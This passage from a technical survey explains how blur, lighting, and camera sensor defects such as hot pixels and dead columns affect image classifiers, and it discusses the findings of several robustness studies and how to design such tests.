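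Glare adds light to an image rather than multiplying the light already there. Light from a low sun can scatter inside the lens and brighten part of the picture, which washes out dark areas and may clip light ones. When a strong light is behind the subject, a camera that sets its exposure for the bright background leaves the subject dark, while exposing for the subject clips the background. Brightening a dark subject later also brightens its noise.

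Light varies in colour as well as strength. A room may have bluish daylight from a window on one side and yellowish light from a lamp on the other. Cameras commonly correct colour with one set of multipliers for the whole picture, so a correction that suits the window side leaves the area near the lamp too yellow. A brightness sweep does not vary the colour of the light, and a sweep that shifts the colour of the whole picture covers only scenes with a single light source.

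Multiplying a clean, well-lit photograph by 0.1 produces a dark picture with the fine detail and low noise of a bright one, whereas a photograph taken in low light is noisy. Yuan and colleagues add that an edit made after the exposure can't bring back information that the camera lost when it took the picture. The photon model fixes part of the problem if the tester undoes the tone curve first and then applies the loss of light, the noise and the gain in that order. It still omits what the camera's image signal processor (ISP) does to the noise. *ELVIS* deliberately leaves out such effects because they differ from one ISP to another.

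Cameras also adjust to low light in ways that introduce other perturbations. A wider lens opening lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. A slower shutter also collects more light but blurs anything that moves, so a classifier may mislabel a street photograph taken at night because of motion blur, even if the photograph is as bright as one taken at noon.

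## Blur from focus and motion

When a picture is out of focus or smeared by movement, each pixel collects light that would reach several pixels in a sharp picture. Testers imitate this by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours.

### Blur as a weighted average

The grid of weights is the kernel. If $x$ is the sharp picture and $k$ is the kernel, the blurred picture is

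$$y(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}k(u,v)\,x(i-u,\,j-v)$$

where $(i,j)$ is a pixel's position and $(u,v)$ is the offset to a neighbour. This operation is convolution, the $*$ in Diamond and colleagues' camera formula. The weights add up to 1, so an area of even colour doesn't change.

| Blur | Weight at offset $(u,v)$ | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | proportional to $e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2s^2}$ | standard deviation $s$ |
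| Defocus (disc) | $1/(\pi r^2)$ within distance $r$, otherwise 0 | radius $r$ |
| Straight-line motion | $1/L$ along a line, otherwise 0 | length $L$ |

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, explain how defocus and motion produce the two camera kernels. The defocus kernel is an image of the lens opening, usually a disc, which grows as the object moves away from the plane of focus. The motion kernel is the path that a point's image traces on the sensor during the exposure, so it is straight only if the direction of movement stays the same. The Gaussian is a convenient bell-shaped substitute that matches neither kernel exactly.

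Blurring a straight edge between black pixels (0) on the left and white pixels (1) on the right turns the last black pixel grey. With $s=1$, the Gaussian gives the centre pixel a weight of 0.399 and the pixels one, two and three steps to either side weights of 0.242, 0.054 and 0.004. The three pixels to the right of the last black pixel are white, so its new value is $0.242+0.054+0.004=0.30$. A disc of radius 2 covers 13 pixels, in columns of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Its two right-hand columns cover white pixels, so the same pixel becomes $(3+1)/13=0.31$.

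| Kernel | 3rd black | 2nd black | Last black | First white | 2nd white | 3rd white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian, $s=1$ | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Disc, $r=2$ | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Motion across the edge, $L=3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Motion along the edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Gaussian and the disc give nearly the same result because a disc of radius $r$ has a standard deviation of $r/2$ along any axis. A line of length $L$ has a standard deviation of about $0.29L$ along its length and zero across it.

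### What each kernel removes

Fine stripes bring out a difference that the edge hides. Any picture is a sum of wavy stripe patterns of different widths and directions, and blur lowers the contrast of each. A pattern's frequency $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. It can't usefully exceed 0.5, where light and dark pixels alternate. A Gaussian blur keeps the fraction

$$e^{-2\pi^2s^2f^2}$$

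of the contrast. With $s=1$, that is 82% at $f=0.1$, 29% at $f=0.25$ and under 1% at $f=0.5$. The fraction never reaches zero, although rounding and noise can bury what remains.

For motion blur, with $f$ measured along the direction of movement, the fraction is

$$\frac{\sin(\pi fL)}{\pi fL}$$

which is zero at $f=1/L$, $2/L$ and so on. Suppose a smear of 4 pixels runs across stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. Every average then takes in exactly one light-dark cycle, and the stripes turn into uniform grey. Between the zeros, the fraction can be negative, which means that light and dark stripes swap places. With $L=4$ and $f=0.375$, about 21% of the contrast survives, reversed. Stripes that run parallel to the movement keep all their contrast. A camera that pans past a fence can therefore erase the upright slats and leave the horizontal rails sharp.

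Defocus also erases some frequencies completely, but in every direction. The lowest is about $f=0.61/r$, or 0.305 for a disc of radius 2. A Gaussian with $s=1$, which blurs an edge almost identically, keeps 16% of the contrast at that frequency. Sweeping Gaussian blur is therefore only a rough substitute for sweeping defocus.

Lens engineers plot the surviving contrast against frequency and call the curve the modulation transfer function. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, note that industry commonly sums up sharpness by the frequency at which half the contrast survives. For a Gaussian blur, this frequency is $0.187/s$. They give about 0.25 cycles per pixel as an example for a good lens and 0.0625 for a poor one, which correspond to Gaussians with $s=0.75$ and $s=3$. A tester who has measured a lens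 can use this conversion to choose realistic blur strengths.

### From a turning camera to the classifier's input

Suppose a camera turns at 10 degrees per second and exposes each picture for 10 milliseconds. If 1,920 pixels cover a field of view of 60 degrees, the smear is

$$10 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1920}{60} = 3.2\ \text{pixels}$$

This figure is an average across the frame. An ordinary lens spreads each degree of the view over more pixels near the sides, so the smear grows from about 2.9 pixels in the middle to 3.9 at the left and right edges.

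Shrinking the picture to 224 pixels wide divides every length by 8.6 and reduces the smear to about 0.4 pixel. Software that shrinks by averaging already combines pixels in blocks 8.6 pixels wide, and the smear widens the averaged area by only about 7%, so the classifier's input hardly changes. In a dark street, the same camera might need a 100-millisecond exposure, which gives a smear of 32 pixels before shrinking and 3.7 after.

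Cropping has the opposite effect. If the system cuts out a distant road sign 60 pixels wide and enlarges it to 224, the smear of 3.2 pixels grows to about 12. The same camera movement can therefore seriously impair a classifier that reads signs while barely affecting one that labels the whole scene.

### Why strengths in pixels don't carry over

The effect of a blur depends on its width relative to the picture and the objects in it. A Gaussian with $s=1$ on a picture 32 pixels wide matches one with $s=7$ on a picture 224 pixels wide, because $224/32=7$. For example, a pattern with eight cycles across the picture has $f=0.25$ on the small picture and $f=0.036$ on the large one. By the frequency formula, a blur with $s=1$ leaves 29% of the pattern's contrast on the small picture and 98% on the large one. Raising $s$ to 7 reduces the contrast on the large picture to 29% as well.

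Tests that use the same $s$ can therefore be very different. The accuracy of Cavey and colleagues' network fell from 87% to 31% on 32-pixel CIFAR-10 pictures at $s=1$, the mildest blur in Dodge and Karam's sweep on ImageNet. Dodge and Karam don't give the size of the pictures they blurred. If the pictures were 224 pixels wide, their strongest setting, $s=9$, corresponds to about 1.3 on a CIFAR-10 picture. If they blurred the original photographs, which are often about 500 pixels wide, it corresponds to only 0.6.

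Equal increases in $s$ don't add equal amounts of blur either. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) tested networks on small images of single cells. Accuracy stayed almost level up to $s=0.4$ and fell quickly from $s=0.8$, which the paper describes as a threshold. The pixel grid probably accounts for part of this. If the software computes the Gaussian at pixel centres, blurring at $s=0.4$ hardly alters the image, because the central pixel keeps about 84% of the total weight, compared with only 25% at $s=0.8$.

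A tester can avoid most of this confusion by giving the blur strength as a fraction of the picture's width or as an angle in the scene.

### Two early studies on ImageNet

Dodge and Karam used only Gaussian blur. Their four networks were the Caffe reference model (a version of the 2012 network AlexNet), VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which have between 7 million and 138 million parameters. In one example, VGG-16 recognised a Persian cat in the sharp picture but labelled it a toy poodle after a small amount of blur ($s=2$). The kernel window was only $4s$ wide, which cuts the Gaussian off at two standard deviations on each side and reduces its spread by about 12%, so the blur was a little milder than the stated values.

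Dodge and Karam also compared VGG-16's internal responses to the sharp and degraded cat images. Blur changed the first layer's responses only slightly but the last convolutional layer's a lot, whereas noise disturbed even the first layer's responses. They suggested that blur removes textures that the networks rely on. One image is weak evidence for this explanation, but later work is consistent with it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Geirhos and colleagues for the finding that reliance on texture makes vision models particularly sensitive to blur.

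Vasiljevic and colleagues tested more kinds of blur and asked why accuracy fell. They resized each ImageNet validation picture to 384 pixels on its shorter side, blurred it and rounded the values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. They then resized it again to one of several scales and classified it with an unmodified VGG-16. Their camera-shake kernels followed 100 random curved paths within a 17 by 17 grid. The table gives top-5 accuracy for three sizes of the shorter side.

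| Blur, in pixels at size 384 | Size 128 | Size 256 | Size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Disc, $r=4$ | 68.5% | 81.5% | 66.9% |
| Disc, $r=8$ | 53.3% | 61.0% | 22.5% |
| Horizontal motion, $L=8$ | 70.7% | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| Camera shake | 58.9% | 69.0% | 44.8% |
| Gaussian, $s=8$ | 30.2% | 17.4% | 3.4% |

The resolution problem also occurs within a single network. Enlarging a blurred picture destroys no information, yet accuracy under the larger disc blur fell from 61.0% at size 256 to 22.5% at size 512. The disc's radius grows from 5.3 to 10.7 pixels between those sizes, while the network's filters span the same number of pixels. The smallest size worked best for the heaviest Gaussian blur, but it lowered accuracy on sharp pictures by about 15 points.

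### Does training on one blur help with another?

Vasiljevic and colleagues then trained VGG-16 for three more passes through the ImageNet training images, using different mixtures of sharp and blurred copies. They tested the resulting networks at size 256.

| Test pictures | No extra training | Sharp and disc 4 | Sharp and discs 2, 4, 6, 8 | Disc 8 only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
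| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Disc, $r=4$ | 81.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| Disc, $r=8$ | 61.0% | 66.9% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 73.2% | 80.8% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion, $L=8$ | 83.3% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

Training with four disc sizes recovered most of the accuracy lost to the largest disc and lowered accuracy on sharp pictures by only 0.3 points. This suggests that the blurred pictures still contained the information needed to classify them, and that the original network failed mostly because its training set lacked blurred pictures. A deblurring program given the exact kernel supports this conclusion. It raised the original network's accuracy from 61.6% to 87.0% on a sample of the pictures, though it took about four minutes per picture. The test pictures had no added sensor noise. In a real camera, noise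 would hide some of the detail weakened by blur, so both methods would probably recover less accuracy.

Whether training on one type of blur helped with another depended on the pair. Camera-shake training helped with discs and straight-line motion. Disc training helped with camera shake but made results on straight-line motion slightly worse. Vasiljevic and colleagues put this down to direction, since a disc weakens fine detail in every direction and a straight smear in only one. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite the study as showing that training on one type of blur isn't enough to generalise to others. That fits the disc columns but understates camera-shake training, which improved results in every blurred row. The clearest warning is the network trained only on the largest disc, which did best on that disc but failed on five out of six sharp pictures.

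The untrained network was also less confident on blurred pictures. The average entropy of its output, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the categories, rose from 1.18 on sharp pictures to 3.80 with the largest disc. Assuming natural logarithms, that is like choosing among about 45 equally likely categories instead of about 3. A system could take another picture when confidence is low, but this won't catch every error. Paul and colleagues show a picture with barely visible motion blur that ResNet-101 misclassified with 41.6% confidence, which is high for a choice among 1,000 categories.

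### Recent results for defocus and motion

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested two much larger networks. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with the category names. Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled pictures, and a small classifier trained on top of it assigns the categories. The defocus figures are averages over disc settings from 1 to 5, and the noise figures over standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.10.

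| Network and test set | Clean | Defocus | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 68.4% | 60.1% | 66.0% |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 86.6% | 82.2% | 85.7% |
| CLIP, Food101 | 92.0% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| DINOv2, Food101 | 94.1% | 87.0% | 89.7% |

In each row, defocus was the worst or second worst of the nine perturbations. The comparison with noise depends on the chosen ranges, since even the strongest noise here is only slightly above ImageNet-C's mildest setting. Both networks lost more on Food101, a dataset of 101 kinds of dish. Dishes differ less in outline than animals and vehicles do, so a classifier may depend more on texture to tell them apart. CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023. Liu and colleagues did not test motion blur.

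*VLM-RobustBench* includes motion blur, but it tests models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. On MMBench, whose questions depend more on the picture than MMMU-Pro's do, mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across nine models, while strong darkening lowered it by 1.6. At high strength, zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, was one of three graded changes that did more harm than flipping the picture upside down. Motion, defocus and Gaussian blur all did less harm. Losses on this benchmark understate the damage to the models' vision, because the models answered 38% to 45% of the questions correctly with no picture. The 8.1-point loss is about a sixth of the accuracy that the picture added.

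Some of the variation between models may come from how they handle resolution. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that Tu and colleagues tested 84 versions of CLIP and found that the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur. The paper also suggests that models that process a picture at several scales, such as Qwen2.5-VL, may partly compensate for blur, while models with one fixed input size may lose fine detail more readily. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the large effect of scale on VGG-16.

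Extra training with blur still works on newer designs such as vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) trained them on several levels of Gaussian blur, and accuracy on 1,000 new blurred pictures rose with the level used in training. The reported test pictures had level 4 blur, the same level used to train the best network, so the result shows that matching the training blur to the test blur helps, but not that heavier training blur is better in general.

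### What a uniform kernel leaves out

All these kernels blur the whole picture equally, but real defocus varies with distance. In a close-up, the subject may be sharp and the background badly blurred, and a simulation needs the distance at every pixel to reproduce that. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, point out that the variation becomes negligible beyond a certain distance, several metres for a typical car camera. A uniform kernel is therefore easier to justify for a road scene than for a phone picture of a flower.

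Lens blur also varies across the frame and with colour. A lens may be sharp in the centre but stretch points into short lines or comet shapes near the corners and add coloured fringes. In 2023, Müller and colleagues built kernels for several of these flaws and matched them in size to the ImageNet-C discs. Accuracy still differed between kernels of the same size, and the ranking of the networks changed with the type of flaw. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost almost 65 points of accuracy under the strongest astigmatism, which blurs mainly along particular directions. Müller and colleagues note that the largest kernels exceed what a real lens would do to a whole picture, although a pedestrian only tens of pixels tall could be blurred that much.

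In a later study, Müller and colleagues calculated blur for 718 real lens designs at several positions in the frame and selected 100 kernels for testing. After evaluating more than 70 models, they concluded that results with disc kernels are only a weak proxy for robustness to real lens blur. *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* searches for the lens blurs that most harm a classifier's performance. These blurs are adversarial perturbations, but a badly made lens might produce them.

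Motion blur is often local too. A car that crosses the view at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from a stationary camera, moves through about 0.43 degrees in 10 milliseconds. At 32 pixels per degree, it smears by about 14 pixels while the road behind it stays sharp. A uniform motion kernel would blur both and remove this difference in sharpness.

Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which exposes the sensor's rows one after another. If the last row starts 20 milliseconds after the first and the camera turns at 10 degrees per second, an upright pole that spans the frame leans by 6.4 pixels, in addition to its 3.2-pixel smear. Under vibration, the speed and direction of movement can change between rows, so the top of a picture may be sharp and the bottom blurred.

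Blurring a finished picture also makes the streaks from bright moving lights too dark. Suppose a headlamp is 20 times as bright as the camera's white level and its image moves across 10 pixels during the exposure. Each pixel on the path receives a tenth of the light, which is still twice the white level, so a real photograph shows a solid white streak. In the finished picture, the lamp has already clipped to 1, so spreading it over 10 pixels on a black background leaves a dark grey streak of 0.1.

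## Dead pixels, hot pixels and dead columns

A faulty pixel affects a small spot at the same place in every picture the camera takes, while blur and noise affect the whole picture. The effect on a classifier depends on the type of fault, whether the camera corrects it, and how the software shrinks or crops the picture.

### What goes wrong in the sensor

A hot pixel still responds to light, but its photodiode leaks, so charge builds up even in darkness. Meneses (2021), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, attributes this to cosmic rays, mainly neutrons, which permanently damage the silicon crystal. The pixel's output is roughly

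$$y=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(g\,(s+dt+b)\big)$$

where $s$ is the signal from the light, $d$ is the leakage per second, $t$ is the exposure time, $b$ is a fixed offset that some hot pixels have, and $g$ is the gain set by the ISO. In a healthy pixel, $d$ and $b$ are close to zero.

The same hot pixel can therefore be invisible by day and obvious at night. Suppose it leaks 20% of the full range per second at ISO 100. In daylight, a 1/1000-second exposure adds 0.02% of the range. At night, a 1/10-second exposure at ISO 1600 adds $0.2\times0.1\times16=0.32$ of the range. After a tone curve with exponent 1/2.2, a pixel that should be black then has a value of about 152 out of 255.

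Stuck pixels, including those stuck at black, usually have a failed transistor. According to Meneses, earlier studies found that they arise only during manufacture. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, note that people often confuse stuck pixels with hot pixels, which can look stuck when their offset is large. The evidence comes from consumer cameras, and they caution that sensors in space, where radiation is stronger, may behave differently. Testers usually simulate defects by painting random pixels black, but this fault seems to be rare in ageing cameras. Bright pixels that vary with exposure would imitate wear more closely.

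A whole row or column can come out black or white, even though its photodiodes still work, if a register, multiplexer or row-select transistor breaks. These parts determine which pixels the sensor reads out and in what order. Phones and most other modern cameras have CMOS sensors, in which either rows or columns can fail. In a CCD, an older design that passes charge from pixel to pixel towards an output, a hot pixel can also leave a fainter line across the picture.

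Cosmic rays also cause brief faults that leave no damage. A particle deposits charge in a few pixels, which appear bright in one picture and normal in the next. Meneses cites an experiment that found 300 to 500 of these flashes per square centimetre of sensor in 1,000 pictures, each exposed for 30 seconds at ISO 3200. If the number of flashes is proportional to exposure time, a camera that exposes for a hundredth of a second would record one flash per square centimetre in every 6,000 to 10,000 pictures.

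### How fast hot pixels accumulate

Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects based on pixel size*, tracked defects in cameras ranging from phones to large professional models. The number of new hot pixels was proportional to the sensor's area, so they worked with the defect density $D$, the number of new hot pixels per year per square millimetre. For CMOS sensors, the best fit was

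$$D\propto S^{-3.07}\,\mathrm{ISO}^{0.5}$$

where $S$ is the width of a pixel. Halving the pixel size multiplies the rate by $2^{3.07}\approx 8.4$, and quadrupling the ISO doubles it. A high ISO does not damage the sensor, but it probably amplifies weak leaks enough for researchers to count them. CCD sensors depend less on pixel size, with an exponent of -2.25, so halving the pixel size multiplies their rate by about 4.8.

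Four times as many pixels of half the width fit into the same area, so the share of CMOS pixels that go bad each year rises by a factor of $8.4/4=2.1$. If a manufacturer halves the pixel width but keeps the number of pixels, the sensor has a quarter of the area and develops 2.1 times as many hot pixels a year.

Meneses gives a later version of the formula that includes the constant needed to calculate actual rates:

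$$D=10^{-1.12}\,S^{-3.15}\,\mathrm{ISO}^{0.522}$$

with $S$ in micrometres. The table applies it to three example cameras at ISO 400.

| Camera | Pixel size | Sensor area | Pixels | New hot pixels per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large camera | 4 µm | 360 mm² | 22.5 million | 8 |
| Video camera, 1,920 by 1,080 | 3 µm | 18.7 mm² | 2.1 million | 1 |
| Phone | 1 µm | 20 mm² | 20 million | 35 |

These numbers are rough. In an earlier fit, the exponent for pixel size was -3.05 ± 0.25, so the effect of halving the pixel size could be anywhere from 7-fold to 10-fold. The constant alone was uncertain by a factor of about 1.8. The steep dependence on pixel size has better support, because the exponent hardly changed when researchers added phones with pixels of 1.1 to 1.5 µm to a fit first made on cameras with pixels of 5 to 10 µm. The counts come from pictures taken in darkness, where even a weak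 leak is detectable, so many of these hot pixels would not show in an ordinary photograph.

Meneses notes that some car makers want their products to last up to 20 years. Over that time, the video camera in the table would develop about 20 hot pixels at ISO 400, or about 60 at ISO 3200. Sixty hot pixels are 0.003% of the camera's pixels, a far lower proportion than most published tests use.

### How cameras hide known defects

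For each pixel on the factory's defect map, the ISP estimates a value from nearby pixels with the same colour filter. In a Bayer sensor, the nearest red neighbours of a red pixel are two positions away.

Averaging the neighbours works well in smooth areas. If the four nearest neighbours read 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, their average of 0.50 is probably very close to the true value. At a sharp edge, two neighbours might read 0.9 and two might read 0.1. Their average is again 0.50, but the true value is probably close to 0.9 or 0.1. A dead column is harder to repair because the pixels above and below are missing too. The ISP must use the columns to the left and right, so a thin upright wire whose image falls entirely on the dead column disappears.

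The factory map doesn't include hot pixels that develop later, so some cameras also check each picture and replace any pixel that is much brighter or darker than all its neighbours of the same colour. This can remove a real point of light, such as a distant lamp. It can also fail when two faulty pixels of the same colour are close together, because neither stands out from all its neighbours.

Operators can also update the map. Gallon and colleagues report that the Cassini and OSIRIS-REx spacecraft both had many broken pixels, which their teams tried to correct through in-flight calibration. Clusters remained a danger, and the OSIRIS-REx team found that more than three broken pixels close together could cause the software to misdetect objects on the asteroid's surface.

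### How demosaicing and compression spread a defect

An uncorrected defect starts as one wrong reading in one colour, and demosaicing passes the error on to neighbouring pixels. The simplest method, bilinear interpolation, averages the nearest two or four readings of the missing colour. If a red pixel reads too high by 1, the red values of the four pixels beside, above and below it rise by a half, and those of the four diagonal neighbours rise by a quarter. The total error is

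$$1+4\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=4$$

so the software has quadrupled the original error. Green pixels are twice as common, so each missing green value is an average of four readings. A faulty green pixel therefore affects only its four nearest neighbours, by a quarter each, and the total error is 2.

More sophisticated methods don't necessarily limit the damage better. Meneses compared several on simulated hot pixels, then saved the results as JPEGs at different compression levels.

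| Processing | Pixels affected by one hot pixel |
|---|---|
| None (raw reading) | 1 |
| Bilinear, green pixel | 5 |
| Bilinear, red or blue pixel | 9 |
| Kimmel's method, red pixel | 36 |
| Bilinear, red pixel, then medium JPEG compression | 256 |

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. Compression rounds off the strengths of the patterns, so an error at one point becomes faint ripples across the whole block. In Meneses's example, the defect affected four blocks, or 256 pixels. The background was a uniform green of value 128, but the green values spread over 27 levels after medium compression and 71 after strong compression. A fully saturated hot pixel on a plain background is an extreme case, and most of the 256 pixels changed only slightly.

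Two hot pixels close together do more damage. In *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019) found that demosaicing and JPEG compression can spread a pair within a 5 by 5 square into a very noticeable blemish of 16 by 16 pixels. They calculated that a 20-megapixel sensor with 128 hot pixels has a 4% chance of containing such a pair. The chance depends on the number of possible pairs, as in the birthday problem, where a small group has a surprisingly high chance of a shared birthday. The 128 pixels form $128\times127/2=8{,}128$ pairs, and any of them might be close together. Doubling the number of hot pixels roughly quadruples the number of pairs and raises the chance to about 15%.

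In a real camera, a dead red pixel that escaped correction would leave a faint, nine-pixel cyan blotch in a photo of a grey wall. Painting one pixel of a finished picture black simulates a different defect, because that pixel loses all three colours and its neighbours stay intact.

### What is left after resizing

Suppose the software shrinks a picture from 1,920 to 224 pixels across by averaging. Each output pixel is the average of a square 8.57 pixels wide, or about 73 original pixels. A single black pixel changes the output by $1/73$, or about 1.4%. On a mid-grey wall with a value of 128, this is less than two grey levels, which presumably would not affect most classifiers.

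A dead column runs through the whole height of each square it crosses, so it removes one part in 8.57 of the square, or about 12%. On the same wall, this leaves a line 15 grey levels too dark from the top of the picture to the bottom. Demosaicing can make the line more prominent. If the column contains the sensor's red pixels, bilinear interpolation halves the red values in the two neighbouring columns, which doubles the dip in red to about 23%.

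When software keeps one pixel from each square and discards the others, the dead pixel has a 1.4% chance of being kept and the dead column a 12% chance. A defect that is kept remains at full strength.

A crop at full resolution keeps any defects it contains. If the system cuts out a road sign 60 pixels wide and enlarges it to 224, one dead pixel grows to cover about 14 pixels of the classifier's input. Most crops, however, contain no defect. A random faulty pixel has a 0.17% chance of lying within a given square of 60 by 60 pixels, so with 20 faulty pixels the chance that at least one lies there is about 3.4%. A single dead column has a 3.1% chance of crossing the square.

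### Experiments on small pictures

Cavey and colleagues changed one to five pixels in pictures from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs, 32 by 32). They set dead pixels to black, hot pixels to white and stuck pixels to random colours. They chose the positions at random and repeated each test 25 times. Their two small networks correctly classified 97.4% of the unaltered digits and 86.9% of the unaltered photographs.

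Dead pixels hardly affected accuracy on the digits, but stuck pixels lowered it by up to about 30 points and hot pixels by about 45. The digits are white on black, so most dead pixels fall on background that is already black, while a hot pixel can look like part of a digit. Cavey and colleagues also cite max pooling as a reason. In this step, the network keeps only the largest value in each small block, which preserves white pixels and usually removes black ones. On the photographs, hot pixels again lowered accuracy the most, but only by about 6 points.

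Marquard, Wright and Marcia (2022), in *Image classification and training with severe data loss*, obtained an MNIST result that seems to conflict with this. They set 20% of the pixels to zero, about 157 in each picture, and a network with 98% accuracy on clean pictures lost only about 20 percentage points. So five white pixels did more than twice as much damage as 157 black ones. The networks differed, but the main reason is probably again the black background. The number of faulty pixels is therefore a poor measure of severity unless the tester also gives their values and describes the pictures.

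Five pixels are also a large share of such small pictures. The same share of a 1,920 by 1,080 sensor would be about 13,000 pixels for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, hundreds of times more than the growth formula predicts over 20 years. Even two changed pixels lowered accuracy on the photographs by at most 2 points, so Cavey and colleagues' conclusion that a small change to a single pixel causes significant losses may hold for digits but not for the photographs. They also describe a stuck pixel as having one or more "sub-pixels" that lack power, which fits a display screen better than a camera sensor, whose pixels record one colour each.

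They then tried three ways of training networks to tolerate the defects:

- **Constant learning:** every training picture contains altered pixels.
- **Incremental learning:** the share of altered pictures grows as training proceeds.
- **Transfer learning:** a network already trained on clean pictures gets new final layers and trains further on altered ones.

All three helped, although accuracy on dead pixels improved only marginally. The type of defect used in training also mattered. With constant learning on CIFAR-10, training with two stuck pixels brought accuracy above 86% for every type of defect and slightly improved it on clean pictures. Training with dead pixels lowered accuracy on hot pixels by up to 4 points. Stuck pixels take random colours, so a network that trains on them probably learns to ignore any isolated odd value instead of one particular colour.

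Marquard and colleagues found the same with larger losses. Networks trained on pixels with random values also coped with missing pixels, but training on missing pixels did not prepare networks for random values. Networks trained with damage to randomly chosen rows, columns or pixels handled other patterns of damage, but those trained with a fixed checkerboard or fixed stripes did not. A classifier trained with a single camera's defect map may therefore tolerate only that map.

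### Traffic signs and simulated camera failures

Atif and colleagues tested a wider range of faults on German, Belgian and Italian traffic signs, which they sorted into nine broad categories by shape and colour. They simulated 13 failures from Ceccarelli and Secci's analysis of vehicle cameras, in 103 configurations. Dirt on the lens accounted for 36 configurations and a broken lens for 15. The other failures included rain, ice, condensation, banding, blur, noise, wrong brightness and missing ISP steps such as demosaicing. For sensor defects, they drew black lines across the signs or turned 50, 200, 500 or 1,000 random pixels black.

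The study used three networks pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet, Inception v3 and MobileNetV2. It trained two versions of each network for each of three countries, making 18 classifiers. The "regular" version was trained further on clean signs, with ordinary scaling and shifting of the pictures. The "augmented" version was trained on the clean signs plus all 103 altered copies.

The regular classifiers struggled with black pixels, black lines, banding, rain and missing demosaicing, while the augmented ones were almost perfect on all of them. Even after augmented training, accuracy on the Italian signs fell to 89.4% in the worst ice configuration, partly because the ice hid much of the sign. Strong brightening and heavy noise also still caused errors.

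Augmented training reduced errors even on clean signs. Errors fell from 82 to 0 on 12,570 German signs, from 46 to 9 on 1,159 Italian signs and from 7 to 3 on 2,505 Belgian signs. Atif and colleagues used an analysis program to examine four signs that only the augmented MobileNetV2 classified correctly. The results suggested that the augmented version relied on a few strong features, while the regular version used many weak ones scattered over the picture.

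Part of the gain may simply come from more training steps. Both versions went through their training pictures ten times in batches of the same size, but the augmented set was 104 times as large, so the augmented classifiers had 104 times as many steps. A fair comparison would give the regular classifiers just as many, with more ordinary variation in the pictures. The near-perfect scores also don't show how the augmented classifiers would handle a new fault, because the tests used the same 103 kinds of damage as the training, though on different signs.

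Atif and colleagues partly addressed this by training MobileNetV2 on clean pictures of Italian signs plus pictures with one type of failure at a time. For 12 of the 13 failures, training on the failure itself helped most. Training on dirty pictures, for example, raised the lowest accuracy on such pictures from 74% to 96%. The exception was condensation, where training on broken-lens pictures worked best. Training on one failure can also protect against another, but a tester can't assume it will.

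The black-pixel settings simulate far more damage than normal wear causes. A thousand black pixels cover 40% of a sign image 50 pixels wide and 2% of one 224 pixels wide. A camera with 20 or even 60 hot pixels would rarely have more than one within a sign. The black lines are more realistic because a single readout fault can cause them.

Both studies used networks that are now old. Cavey and colleagues built their own small networks, and the three in the traffic-sign study date from 2012 to 2018. The studies' numbers therefore don't indicate how current models perform, but the effects of black backgrounds, picture size and the choice of training defects come mostly from the pictures and the test design.

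### One camera has one map

The most important design mistake is drawing new random defects for every test image. A real sensor's permanent defects appear at the same positions in every picture. Defects that change with each image simulate brief flashes from cosmic rays, not permanent damage.

Let $d_m$ be the program that applies defect map $m$ to a picture. The accuracy of a classifier $f$ with that one camera is

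$$A(m)=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(d_m(x))=y\big)$$

A test with new defects in each image estimates the average of $A(m)$ over all possible maps. This average is correct for a large fleet of cameras, but it hides the differences between them. Suppose 95 out of 100 cameras have harmless maps and reach 90% accuracy, while five have a dead column in a bad place and reach 50%. The test result would be 88%, which no camera in the fleet actually gets, and it would not show that five cameras are far less accurate than the rest.

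Testing with new defects in each image also makes errors look easier to correct than they are. Many systems combine several frames to classify an object. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of error, a majority vote over five frames is wrong only 0.12% of the time. If a dead column causes the errors and the object stays at the same place on the sensor, all five frames are wrong together, so the error rate remains 5%. For a moving object, the rate will usually be between these two values.

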